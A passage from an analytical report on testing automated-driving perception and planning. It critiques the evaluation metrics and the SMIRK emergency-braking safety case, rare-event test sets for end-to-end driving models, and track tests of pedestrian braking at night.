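The planner-based metrics predicted collisions worst, even though they used the same planner that drove the car. Average precision weighted by inverse distance predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. It predicted the driving score less well because, as Schreier and colleagues explain, it favors cautious cars that complete less of the route.

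With 16 detectors, the measured 0.770 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.44 to 0.92, so part of the gap could be chance. Including half-trained detectors widens the range of quality, which tends to raise all the correlations. Schreier and colleagues didn't test PKL, and another planner could produce a different ranking. A distance between plans also doesn't distinguish stopping too early from stopping too late, which may be one reason it predicted collisions poorly.

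More recent evidence doesn't settle the matter for PKL either, because Liao and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison. In their simulations, a geometric score that needs no planner tracked collisions best. So there is fairly good evidence that some safety-aware metrics predict collisions better than mAP, but it supports simple geometric metrics more than metrics that compare plans.

PKL is probably more useful for finding individual errors worth investigating than for ranking detectors. The worst scene it found for MEGVII contained a phantom vehicle directly ahead, which made a truck appear to move backwards and caused the planner to stop. A closed-loop test can then check whether the car would have stopped. Running every detector through such tests is slow. In Schreier and colleagues' study, the offline metrics took about four minutes per detector, while the simulated drives took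 three days.

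## SMIRK: a published safety case for pedestrian emergency braking

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For a perception model, it has to explain why a particular miss rate is low enough, which no metric can do on its own. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians.

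SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its code, test reports and 185 GB of images are public, so outsiders can check the safety argument against the data. The operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system has to handle, is deliberately narrow. It covers a single-lane asphalt road through green fields on a clear day, with no other traffic. The car drives at up to 70 km/h and meets at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

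### How SMIRK handles one frame

SMIRK has a radar and a single forward-facing camera. Each decision to brake goes through these steps:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their current velocities. If it is under 4 seconds, the camera image goes to the detector.
2. The detector, a small network from the YOLOv5 family, looks for a pedestrian and reports one if its confidence is high enough (0.448 or more).
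3. The OOD detector judges whether the part of the image inside the detector's box resembles the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian isn't flying.
5. If every check agrees, SMIRK brakes at full power.

Every step after the first can only prevent braking. If the OOD detector rejects a real pedestrian, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver, just as it would if no pedestrian had been detected. Other systems might instead slow the car when they reject an object as unfamiliar.

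### AMLAS, the method behind the argument

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Its six stages are defining the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it in the complete system. Each stage ends with a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a document, such as a test report. SMIRK's case has 34 such items.

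The method starts from hazards of the whole vehicle and derives requirements that a tester can measure on a model. In one example, the vehicle must identify pedestrians near a crossing when it is 50 metres away. The resulting requirements for the model include detecting any person in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such measures are only proxies for safety, because some errors have worse consequences than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more serious than reading it as 30.

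AMLAS also requires three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second. Independent testers then use the third, the verification data, to test the finished model. For SMIRK, these testers were engineers at the company Infotiv who had no part in developing the model.

### From two hazards to a set of limits

Workshop participants identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which its developers call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), an earlier paper on SMIRK, names ghost braking as the main hazard because it can cause a rear-end collision.

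SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this vehicle-level requirement into two requirements for the perception component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is under 4 seconds (the "if"), and it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data (the "only if"). The second requirement works well only if real pedestrians resemble the training data.

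These requirements lead to six performance limits:

- within 80 metres, identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%;
- within 50 metres, miss no more than 7%;
- within 80 metres, make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive frames, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once;
- locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres;
- process at least ten frames a second.

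Four robustness requirements add that the component must work throughout the ODD and for pedestrians of any upright pose, size and appearance.

The 93% figure comes from the AMLAS example, which was only an illustration. Borg and colleagues say they validated the figure in a feasibility study and in later system tests. They adapted the other limits from earlier research. None of the limits follows from a stated level of acceptable risk, although Hawkins and colleagues treat such a level as a basic input to the method.

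Part of the missing derivation is simple. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, which is consistent with the 80-metre range in the limits. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 27.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is in view from the start, SMIRK has about 2.6 seconds to spare and could miss 25 frames in a row without a collision. If the pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead, SMIRK could miss only one. A limit derived from the hazard would therefore specify how many consecutive frames the system may miss at each distance, and how often it may exceed that number. Setting the permitted frequency also requires an estimate of how often the driver would fail to brake.

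The five-frame requirement comes closest to this, and it is stricter than the 7% limit. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in 4.2% of five-frame sequences. Keeping that share to 1% would require a miss rate of about 3.3%.

### Eight figures in an empty landscape

The simulator's catalog supplied eight human figures and five geometric shapes, which represent strange objects. Each human figure crosses the road or walks along it in 616 scripted runs that vary in speed, angle and distance. Borg and colleagues chose the mix of figures to resemble pedestrian deaths in Sweden, where men account for 57% of deaths and people under 20 for 12%. In SMIRK's data, these shares are 50% and 12.5%. Borg and colleagues also raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% for fairness.

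They then divided the figures among the three datasets so that no figure appears in more than one.

| Dataset | People | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

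This split makes the test harder and more informative, because a network cannot pass by remembering a figure it saw in training. But it also means that the data are balanced only when all three datasets are combined, and the training data contain no children or construction workers. Hawkins and colleagues warn about this kind of imbalance, citing a kidney-failure model whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%).

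It also leaves each demographic slice of the verification data with only one human figure. The "male" slice has 69,292 images, but they all show the same construction worker, so they can't support a claim about men in general.

### How the OOD detector learned what is familiar

SMIRK's OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. It works well on images like those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK's compresses its input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers. The error is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values, and SMIRK rejects any detection with an error above 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that threshold corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per pixel.

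At first, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. It responded to large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange shape on the road barely affected its reconstruction error because most of the image was ordinary background. They got the best results by cutting out the contents of the pedestrian detector's box and stretching them to the proportions of an average pedestrian. A new pedestrian detector that draws its boxes differently could therefore change which pedestrians the OOD detector rejects.

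The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, probably because few training images show a pedestrian that near. SMIRK therefore skips the check for objects less than 10 metres away. Only the detector and the plausibility rules would screen a strange object that first appears at 8 metres.

Borg and colleagues set the threshold so that the number of rejected validation images roughly equals the number of images with a strange object. By the published proportions, about 64 of the 27,843 validation images show a cylinder. A threshold that rejects 64 images could reject all the cylinders, or 50 cylinders and 14 people, and either result would satisfy the rule. The rule does not account for the miss rate or the harm each kind of error could cause.

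Once the OOD detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps it rejected, whatever later frames show. This prevents a cone from being accepted after repeated checks, but it also removes the margin of 25 frames. If the detector rejects a pedestrian in the first frame it checks, SMIRK will never brake for that person.

### Testing the detector and its monitor together

The table shows the results on the verification data for the four error limits. The tests use the common IoU threshold of 0.5.

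| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The pedestrian detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections. Adding the OOD detector brings them within the limit but raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Testing either part on its own would not reveal this trade-off, because the pedestrian detector would appear excellent at finding people and the OOD detector rejected every cube and pyramid.

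In the last row, the complete system fails the requirement as written, because its result is 2.3% and the requirement allows only 1%. Borg and colleagues compared the result with a limit of 3% and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. The first row is also hard to interpret. It divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a detector that found everybody would score only 96.3%. The detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians within 80 metres on its own and 98.0% with the OOD detector.

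Borg and colleagues also published the counts for each slice, and the miss rates below come from those counts. "Partly visible" means the pedestrian's box touches the edge of the image.

| Slice | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 65,330 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
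| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly visible | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Male (construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Female (businesswoman) | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child (boy) | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The OOD detector adds 2,762 misses, of which 2,546 are images of the construction worker, 203 of the boy and 13 of the businesswoman. All of the added misses are within 50 metres, where the worker appears in about 29,000 images, so the complete system misses him in about 9% of them, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately only for the child, whom they describe as the most troublesome slice, and they do not mention the worker when discussing the results.

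This is probably because he is dressed unlike the three figures in the training data. The internal test did not reveal the problem, because its two figures wore ordinary clothes and the OOD detector added only 21 misses. Tending to reject road workers is a serious fault in an emergency braking system, because they often work in the road.

The child's results are less worrying than they look, because 4,035 of the 4,329 misses with the OOD detector were more than 80 metres away, where the boy covers only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, the system missed him in 0.6% of images. That miss rate is far lower than those of the detectors Li and colleagues tested on real streets, but these images show one boy in full daylight with nothing else in view. The system did worst on partly visible pedestrians, though that slice has only 1,031 images and includes nobody hidden behind a parked car.

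The overall false-detection rate is similarly misleading. It is low because the verification data include only about 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, or 0.5% of the test. Without the OOD detector, the pedestrian detector made 456 false detections on these images. The OOD detector rejected all 456, but it also rejected six correctly detected pedestrians for every false detection it removed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often SMIRK would encounter pedestrians and strange objects and how often drivers would brake in time, and the safety case doesn't estimate these frequencies.

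For a given slice, the joint miss rate is

joint miss rate = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*,

where *m* is the detector's miss rate and *r* is the share of detected pedestrians that the OOD detector rejects. For the worker at all distances, *m* is 0.08% and *r* is 3.77%, which gives 3.85%. A better detector could lower this by at most 0.08 points. To improve the result substantially, the developers would have to retrain the OOD detector with more varied clothing or raise its threshold, and then check that it still rejects the shapes.

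### Driving tests in the simulator

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in closed loop. Combining the values for starting point, distance, appearance, speed and direction gives 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios. They selected 25 that together include every pair of values, such as "child" with "far away", and 13 scenarios with shapes. They then repeated the scenarios, randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%.

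SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked at the first opportunity in all 25 original pedestrian scenarios, avoiding a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact. In the second, the pedestrian ran toward the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 m/s to 15.99 m/s before impact. The paper does not explain this result, which is hard to reconcile with braking at the first opportunity because half a second of braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the speed by 4 m/s.

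These tests were too few to reveal the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios, or eight runs with repetitions. If SMIRK had a 9% chance of rejecting him at the deciding moment in each run, it would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight. The frame counts also don't show how often SMIRK would fail to brake for him, because SMIRK stores earlier rejections. To measure that, testers would need to count the runs in which the OOD detector rejects him before braking begins.

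### Triggering conditions and rare cases in ISO 21448

Alongside AMLAS, SMIRK's developers followed a draft of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when no part is broken. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at Bosch (2023), explains the standard's model of cause and effect. A triggering condition in the scene activates a weakness in a component, which then gives a wrong output that may lead to dangerous behavior. In SMIRK, the triggering condition would be the worker's appearance, and the weakness would be the autoencoder's narrow training. The wrong output is the rejection, and the dangerous behavior is a failure to brake.

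The standard requires developers to verify that the system handles known dangerous scenarios, then to look for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk from them is acceptable. After release, they must monitor the system to check their estimate of this risk and to find new risks. SMIRK's tests cover known scenarios by stepping through a grid of speeds, angles and distances. Borg and colleagues left automated searches for unknown failures to future work.

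Abrecht and colleagues describe risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event that could kill may matter as much as a frequent one that causes minor injuries. Ordinary training ignores severity unless developers give severe cases more weight or include more images of them, as SMIRK's developers did by modeling their data on deaths. Developers must also argue that the cases missing from the data add little to the remaining risk.

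ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Abrecht and colleagues wrote. They say it adopts the idea of "safety concerns", their term for the sources of a network's weaknesses. These include changes in the world after training and training data that don't cover the whole ODD. Developers who organized a safety case around these concerns would have to identify which kinds of clothing the training data lack, even if no test had revealed a failure.

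*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a later review from York, distinguishes inputs outside the ODD from inputs inside it that the training data cover poorly. SMIRK's requirements don't make this distinction. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may be unfamiliar to the model. SMIRK's cubes and its construction worker are both unfamiliar to the autoencoder, but the car should brake for the worker. The usual measures of OOD detection count flagging him as a success, which illustrates Guérin and colleagues' objection to those measures.

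### From the simulator to a road vehicle

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of simulated images. Nothing in a scene varies unless a script changes it, apart from clouds drifting across the sky. This particularly weakens the tests for ghost braking, because SMIRK's road has only geometric shapes in place of the bins, signs and animals found on a real one. Abrecht and colleagues similarly argue that, since nobody can specify every detail of the world, the data should include random details that nobody specified. They say recording in many real situations can provide these in a way that synthetic images cannot.

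The radar is simulated too. Every pedestrian gives the same echo, and every shape gives the echo of a sphere. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic echoes might have changed the driving test results. In earlier work, some of these researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so SMIRK's figures may not even carry over to another simulator.

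SMIRK's developers expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but say that the work on data and deployment would change the most. The form of the requirements, such as a limit on consecutive misses, does seem transferable, but the numbers would need a new justification. A car on public roads encounters several people at once, including in rain and at night. Its makers would need images of many different people on real roads for each slice of the data, and would have to test the detector and its monitor together on all of them.

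They would also need evidence about drivers. SMIRK's safety case allows more misses than ghost braking, on the assumption that an attentive driver can brake. Hawkins and colleagues say that such assumptions should take account of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic system. No human driver took part in SMIRK's tests, so the tests did not measure how often a person would notice in time that the car was not going to brake.

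## Rare-event test sets for end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path and may never produce a list of detected objects. SMIRK's testers could count how often its detector missed the boy or the construction worker because it drew a box around each person it found. Without detections, testers can't compute a miss rate or use a planner-based metric such as PKL, which takes detections as input. If the planned path runs through a cyclist, they can't tell whether the model failed to recognize the cyclist or recognized the cyclist and still planned a bad path.

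Testers score an end-to-end driving model on the path it plans, which reveals a perception failure only if the scene requires the car to react. On an empty straight road, a model that detects nothing can still drive correctly. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of the nuScenes dataset in which continuing the car's past motion scored well without any camera images. A useful test therefore needs scenes in which the correct path depends on something unusual.

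### How Waymo selected its rare events

Xu and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describe a dataset of 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, 1,505 of them for testing. The rare events in Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* include a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. The model receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a command to go straight, left or right. It must output the car's position for every quarter-second of the next five seconds.

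To find such events, the team combined fixed rules with a language model that can interpret images, and sorted the driving logs into 11 types, such as construction, cyclists, cut-ins and debris. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of driving, this automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and accepted 30% of them, which leaves about 0.03%, or one mile in 3,100. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* gives 0.003%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

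The rules depend on automatic labels from Waymo's own detection, tracking and prediction software. If that software fails to detect an object, no rule can apply to it, so the search may miss some of the hardest cases for perception. People picked the scenes for one of the 11 types by hand, which should recover a few of these cases.

### Distance from the recorded path

The usual score for a planned path is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded car's positions at the same moments. It measures how closely a model imitates one human driver on one occasion.

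Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide one-way street. The recorded driver passes it on the left, leaving 0.7 metres between the car and a cyclist, while the right side of the street is free. The table gives the distance in metres between the recorded path and two other plans.

| Plan | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the box on the right | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.20 |
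| Passes on the left, drifting toward the cyclist | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The second plan hits the cyclist, yet its error is a quarter of the first plan's. Stopping in front of the box would score far worse than either. If the recorded car continues at 10 m/s and the planned car brakes at 5 m/s², they are 40 metres apart after five seconds, and the average error is 20.5 metres.

Scores based on simulated collisions require the positions and future movements of everything nearby. Xu and colleagues point out that these are hard to supply for a flock of birds. Such scores also tend to heavily penalize leaving the road, although that may be the right response in an emergency.

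### The rater feedback score

Waymo's alternative uses human judgment. Experts rate three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and at least one of them must get more than 6. Around each rated path, at 3 and 5 seconds ahead, lies a trust region with one limit along the direction of travel and another across it. A plan inside the region receives that path's rating. Outside it, the score falls off quickly:

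score = *s* × 0.1<sup>(*r* − 1)</sup>,

where *s* is the rating of the nearest path and *r* is the plan's distance from it divided by the limit, taking whichever direction gives the larger ratio. The limits shrink with speed, from their full size at 11 m/s to half below 1.4 m/s. At 6.2 m/s, the factor is 0.75, so a sideways limit of 2 metres (an invented value) would become 1.5 metres. A plan 1.8 metres to the side of a path rated 8 would then score 8 × 0.1<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 5.0.

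The first plan in the box example now scores well if the experts also rated a path on the right. The second may score just as well, because a drift of 0.8 metres can fall inside the trust region of the recorded path. The metric allows even larger errors along the path. According to Waymo, that limit is four times the one in an earlier metric because cameras measure depth imprecisely. But an error of a few metres along the path can mean that a car hits a pedestrian instead of stopping in time.

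Plans outside every trust region get at least 4 points. A plan that leaves all three rated paths and hits a wall therefore scores higher than a plan that follows a path rated 2, which gets 2 points. The final score averages the 11 event types, so such failures barely lower it. A model that scores 8.5 in nine scenes out of ten and 4 in the tenth averages 8.05, about the level of the leading models.

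### Additional threats in 151 scenes

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (June 2026), Sun, Zheng and colleagues tested both scores against a more direct criterion, whether the planned path adds a danger that the recorded human drive did not have. They used 151 scenes from Waymo's validation set, leaving out those with an unclear future, a trivial human path or faulty camera data. People compared each plan with the human drive. Language-model agents then assigned any threat to one of 32 categories, which the team had derived from California's driver handbook, and human reviewers settled the doubtful cases.

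| Model | Average displacement error | Scenes with an added threat | Scenes with a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The model with the lowest displacement error added threats most often. Poutine and RAP differ by about 21 scenes, more than chance would readily explain, while VMA and RAP differ by only three. A developer therefore can't use small differences in displacement error to pick the safer model, although three models with errors within 0.2 metres of one another are not enough to show that lower error makes driving more dangerous. Within a single model, larger errors went with more threats, particularly when error was measured over five seconds instead of three.

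The rater feedback score indicated threats less reliably than displacement error did. Even among the plans with the highest ratings, 40% added a threat. According to Sun and colleagues, one cause is that three rated paths cover few of the plans a model might produce.

The annotators were told to mark every plausible future risk, and the largest group of threats concerns low-quality driving, so the 65% is not a collision rate. The three annotators who were researchers on the project agreed with one another on 79% of scenes, but the other two were less consistent, so outside testers might get different rates. VMA is also the team's own model.

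Sun and colleagues also argue that their labels identify difficult scenes, because the scenes with threats overlap by 73% between models, while the worst tenth of scenes by displacement error overlaps by only 56% between Poutine and RAP. However, these percentages have different baselines. Two random sets containing 65% and 51% of the scenes would overlap by about 40%, and two random tenths by about 5%. Relative to chance, displacement error does rather well at finding scenes that are hard for both models.

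### KITScenes LongTail and its mean errors

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes KITScenes LongTail, another set of rare events, recorded in Germany around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It has 1,000 nine-second scenarios, 400 of them for testing. They include construction zones, heavy rain, snow, night driving, accidents, road closures and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The set also includes some ordinary intersections to test whether a model follows instructions, which can be as specific as "overtake truck driving on the right".

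The multi-maneuver score compares a plan with three reference paths per scenario. A path like the expert's earns 10 points, the same maneuver at the wrong speed earns 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction earns 4, leaving the road earns 1, and crashing earns 0. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. A plan that only partly resembles a reference earns a proportional share of that reference's points, so a similarity of 0.75 to a wrong-speed path earns 5.25. A plan that resembles no reference earns 3.5.

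Unlike Waymo's score, this one can be zero for a plan that resembles a known crash. But three references can't include every way to crash, so a plan that would crash in an unforeseen way may still score 3.5 points. In simulated drives by one model, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with the result of the whole drive, compared with −0.45 for displacement error. The correlation is stronger, but it still leaves about two thirds of the variation in results unexplained.

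The dataset appeared in March 2026, and the results below come from a later revision of the paper. The last four models are reasoning models, which produce a written explanation as well as a path.

| Model | Mean error | Median error | Mean multi-maneuver score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 10.90 m | 6.79 m | 3.29 |
| DMAD | 10.04 m | 5.51 m | 3.52 |
| Epona | 17.67 m | 12.57 m | 2.74 |
| AutoVLA | 22.12 m | 7.92 m | 3.13 |
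| OneVL | 3.70 m | 2.72 m | 3.91 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 3.30 m | 2.67 m | 4.69 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 2.51 m | 1.91 m | 5.06 |

AutoVLA's mean error is twice UniAD's, but its median error is only 17% higher. A minority of very bad plans can produce this pattern. If seven scenes have an error of 8 metres and three have an error of 55, the median is 8 and the mean is 22.1. On a motorway, one misjudged speed is enough to cause such an error. If a plan has a car standing still when it is actually travelling at 110 km/h, the plan is wrong by about 76 metres on average over five seconds. The mean therefore depends heavily on fast scenes, while the median doesn't show how bad the worst plans are. A safety engineer needs to know the share of scenes in which the plan is dangerous, and neither figure gives this.

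The medians of the multi-maneuver score are even less informative, because for five of the seven models, including both versions of Alpamayo, the median is exactly 3.5, the value for a plan that resembles no reference. Wagner and colleagues interpret mean scores near 4 as a sign that typical plans are safe but ignore the instruction. A mean of 4 can equally come from a mixture of good plans, crashes and plans that the references don't cover.

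### Do reasoning models handle rare events better?

Three of the four reasoning models beat all the others on every measure in the table, and Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare events. The fourth, AutoVLA, has the worst mean error of all the models and a lower multi-maneuver score than UniAD or DMAD. The models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

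An experiment in the same paper comes closer to doing so. Removing the reasoning slightly raised the score for both versions of Alpamayo and for AutoVLA, and slightly lowered it for OneVL, with no change exceeding 0.16 points. Alpamayo's good performance on these scenes therefore doesn't seem to come from the text it writes before driving.

A tester who wants to know whether the car will avoid a cyclist has to score the planned path, even if the model writes that a cyclist is ahead and that it will slow down. This text might seem to show what the model has recognized, in place of the missing list of objects, but the path often doesn't match it. Across ten reasoning models, the path contradicted at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2, the best planner, carried out all its stated actions in only 14%. For eight of the ten models, a simple controller that followed the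 stated actions drove better than the model's own path, so the text often contained useful information that the path didn't reflect.

### OpenLongTail's collision rates

All of these scores are open-loop. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests of Alpamayo R1, an earlier model in the Alpamayo series. Its simulator, AlpaSim, reconstructs recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and renders new camera images as the model steers.

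The paper is mainly about training data. Videos of rare events often come from a single dashboard camera, but Alpamayo needs several views. OpenLongTail generates the missing side and rear views. Liu and colleagues then trained Alpamayo R1 further on different mixtures of data and counted collisions. The table omits the versions trained on real views of rare events, which had the same collision rates as those trained on generated views.

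| Event type | Implied cases | No further training | 10,000 random drives added | Generated views from Nvidia data also added | Generated views from Waymo data also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex intersection | 8 | 71.4% | 25.0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Cyclist | 2 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uncommon vehicle | 6 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Work zone | 2 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 18 | 58.8% | 11.1% | 0% | 5.6% |

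The paper doesn't give the number of cases behind each rate, so the second column lists the smallest numbers that fit the percentages. The exception is the first result for intersections, 71.4%, which fits five collisions in seven cases. The overall rates fit the same counts exactly, with 10 collisions in 17 cases for the first result and 2, 0 and 1 in 18 for the others. The paper mentions 53 events with two runs each, but no whole number of collisions in 53 events or 106 runs gives the printed averages.

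If the counts are right, most of the improvement came from ordinary driving. Adding 10,000 randomly chosen drives cut collisions from 10 to 2, and adding generated rare events eliminated the remaining two. With zero collisions in two cyclist cases, the true collision rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence, using the exact form of the 3/*n* bound. With zero in 18 cases, it could be as high as 15%, or higher if some of those cases are repeated runs of the same event.

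The return to 12.5% at intersections reflects a single collision. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the Waymo data, which contain no scenes of police officers or workers directing traffic, while the Nvidia data contain 62. The explanation is plausible, and a general driving score for these intersections also fell, from 0.747 to 0.699, but one collision is weak evidence for it.

### Rare for whom?

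The test sets define "rare" in different ways. Waymo measures rarity by miles driven. KITScenes compares its scenes with nuScenes, where 88% of scenes are in daylight and no car drives much faster than 60 km/h. By that standard, overtaking at 100 km/h counts as rare, although it is common on German motorways. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires the unusual element to change how the car drives, for example by making it brake or yield. A language model selected the clips, and people confirmed 82% of the model's choices.

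None of these definitions depends on the tested model's training data. A deer at night is an unknown object for a model trained without any animals in its data, an underrepresented case for one trained on a few deer, and neither for one trained on thousands. UniAD's public version was trained on nuScenes, so fast overtaking is new to it, but the same scene may be routine for a model whose maker has many motorway recordings. Part of the gap between UniAD and Alpamayo could therefore come from how many such scenes each was trained on.

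Outsiders often can't check whether a model's training data included similar rare events. Wagner and colleagues also tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose makers don't publish their training data. With a single front-camera image, all three scored higher than UniAD did with all its cameras. They may have generalized from everyday knowledge or trained on many videos of snow and road closures. The score is the same either way, but generalization would give more reason to expect success with an event that nobody has filmed.

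The test scenes may also have entered the training data. Waymo withholds the last eight seconds of each test segment, so models can't learn the answers from the public data. But the 151 scenes that Sun and colleagues used come from the validation set, whose full recordings are public, and a later model may have trained on them. Recording new events after a developer has finished training a model would rule this out. Where that isn't possible, a failure in a rare event is still evidence of a weakness, but a success shows only that the model can handle that event, which it may have seen in training.

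### Generated scenes as evidence

Generated scenes could supply events that no model has trained on, but their value depends on how much of each scene is real. AlpaSim starts from a recorded drive and keeps its road layout, signs and traffic. The renderer mainly has to show the scene from nearby positions the recording car never occupied. This can be a serious limitation in a rare event, because a model that swerves leaves the recorded path when its decision matters most.

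Far more of the content in OpenLongTail's side and rear views is invented, since the front camera may never have seen what was there. On unfamiliar scenes, their typical pixel error was roughly 22% to 26% of the full brightness range. Liu and colleagues use these views for training, where a plausible street can help even if it isn't the real one. In a test, invented views would be a problem because the generator could leave out a cyclist who was really beside the car, making a swerve into that space look safe.

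Like the simulated pedestrians in CARLA, generated scenes are more useful for finding failures than for measuring how often they happen, because the model may react differently to rendered images than to real ones. Testers can check for this difference on a reconstructed drive by giving the model the original images and images rendered from the same positions, then comparing the planned paths. Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

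## Track tests of emergency braking: darkness, children and reflective clothing

In a track test, a real car drives toward a dummy pedestrian on a closed road. This tests the sensors, the perception model, the rule that decides when to brake and the brakes together. Testers record whether the car touched the dummy and, if it did, how fast it was going. They don't need labels or compute a miss rate. A car can still pass if its detector misses the dummy in a few frames but it brakes in time, and it fails if it brakes too late, even if it detected the dummy in every frame.

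Euro NCAP, a European program that rates new cars for buyers, sets out a typical procedure in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026). The car must stay within 5 centimetres of its intended line and no more than 1 km/h above the chosen speed. A moving platform carries a dummy across the road, timed so that a chosen point on the car's front would hit the dummy if the car did not react. The run ends when the car stops, touches the dummy or no longer has the dummy in its path.

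The meeting point strongly affects how hard the test is. On a car 1.8 metres wide, a point 25% of the way across is 0.45 metres from the edge. A dummy walking at 5 km/h covers that distance in 0.32 seconds. A car braking from 40 km/h at 8 m/s² needs 7.7 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 0.69 seconds before it would otherwise hit the dummy, which is almost 0.4 seconds before the dummy steps into its path. With a meeting point at 75%, the dummy is in the path for almost a second before contact.

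### Three cars and four outfits

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organization funded by insurers, used track tests to find out whether bright clothing and street lighting help cars avoid pedestrians at night. It publicized the results in January 2025. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, describe the experiment. Three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, approached an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at 40 km/h (25 mph). According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the dummy wore one of four outfits:

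- a black sweatshirt and black pants;
- a retroreflective jacket with black sweatpants;
- the black outfit with retroreflective strips on the limbs and joints;
- a white sweatshirt and white pants.

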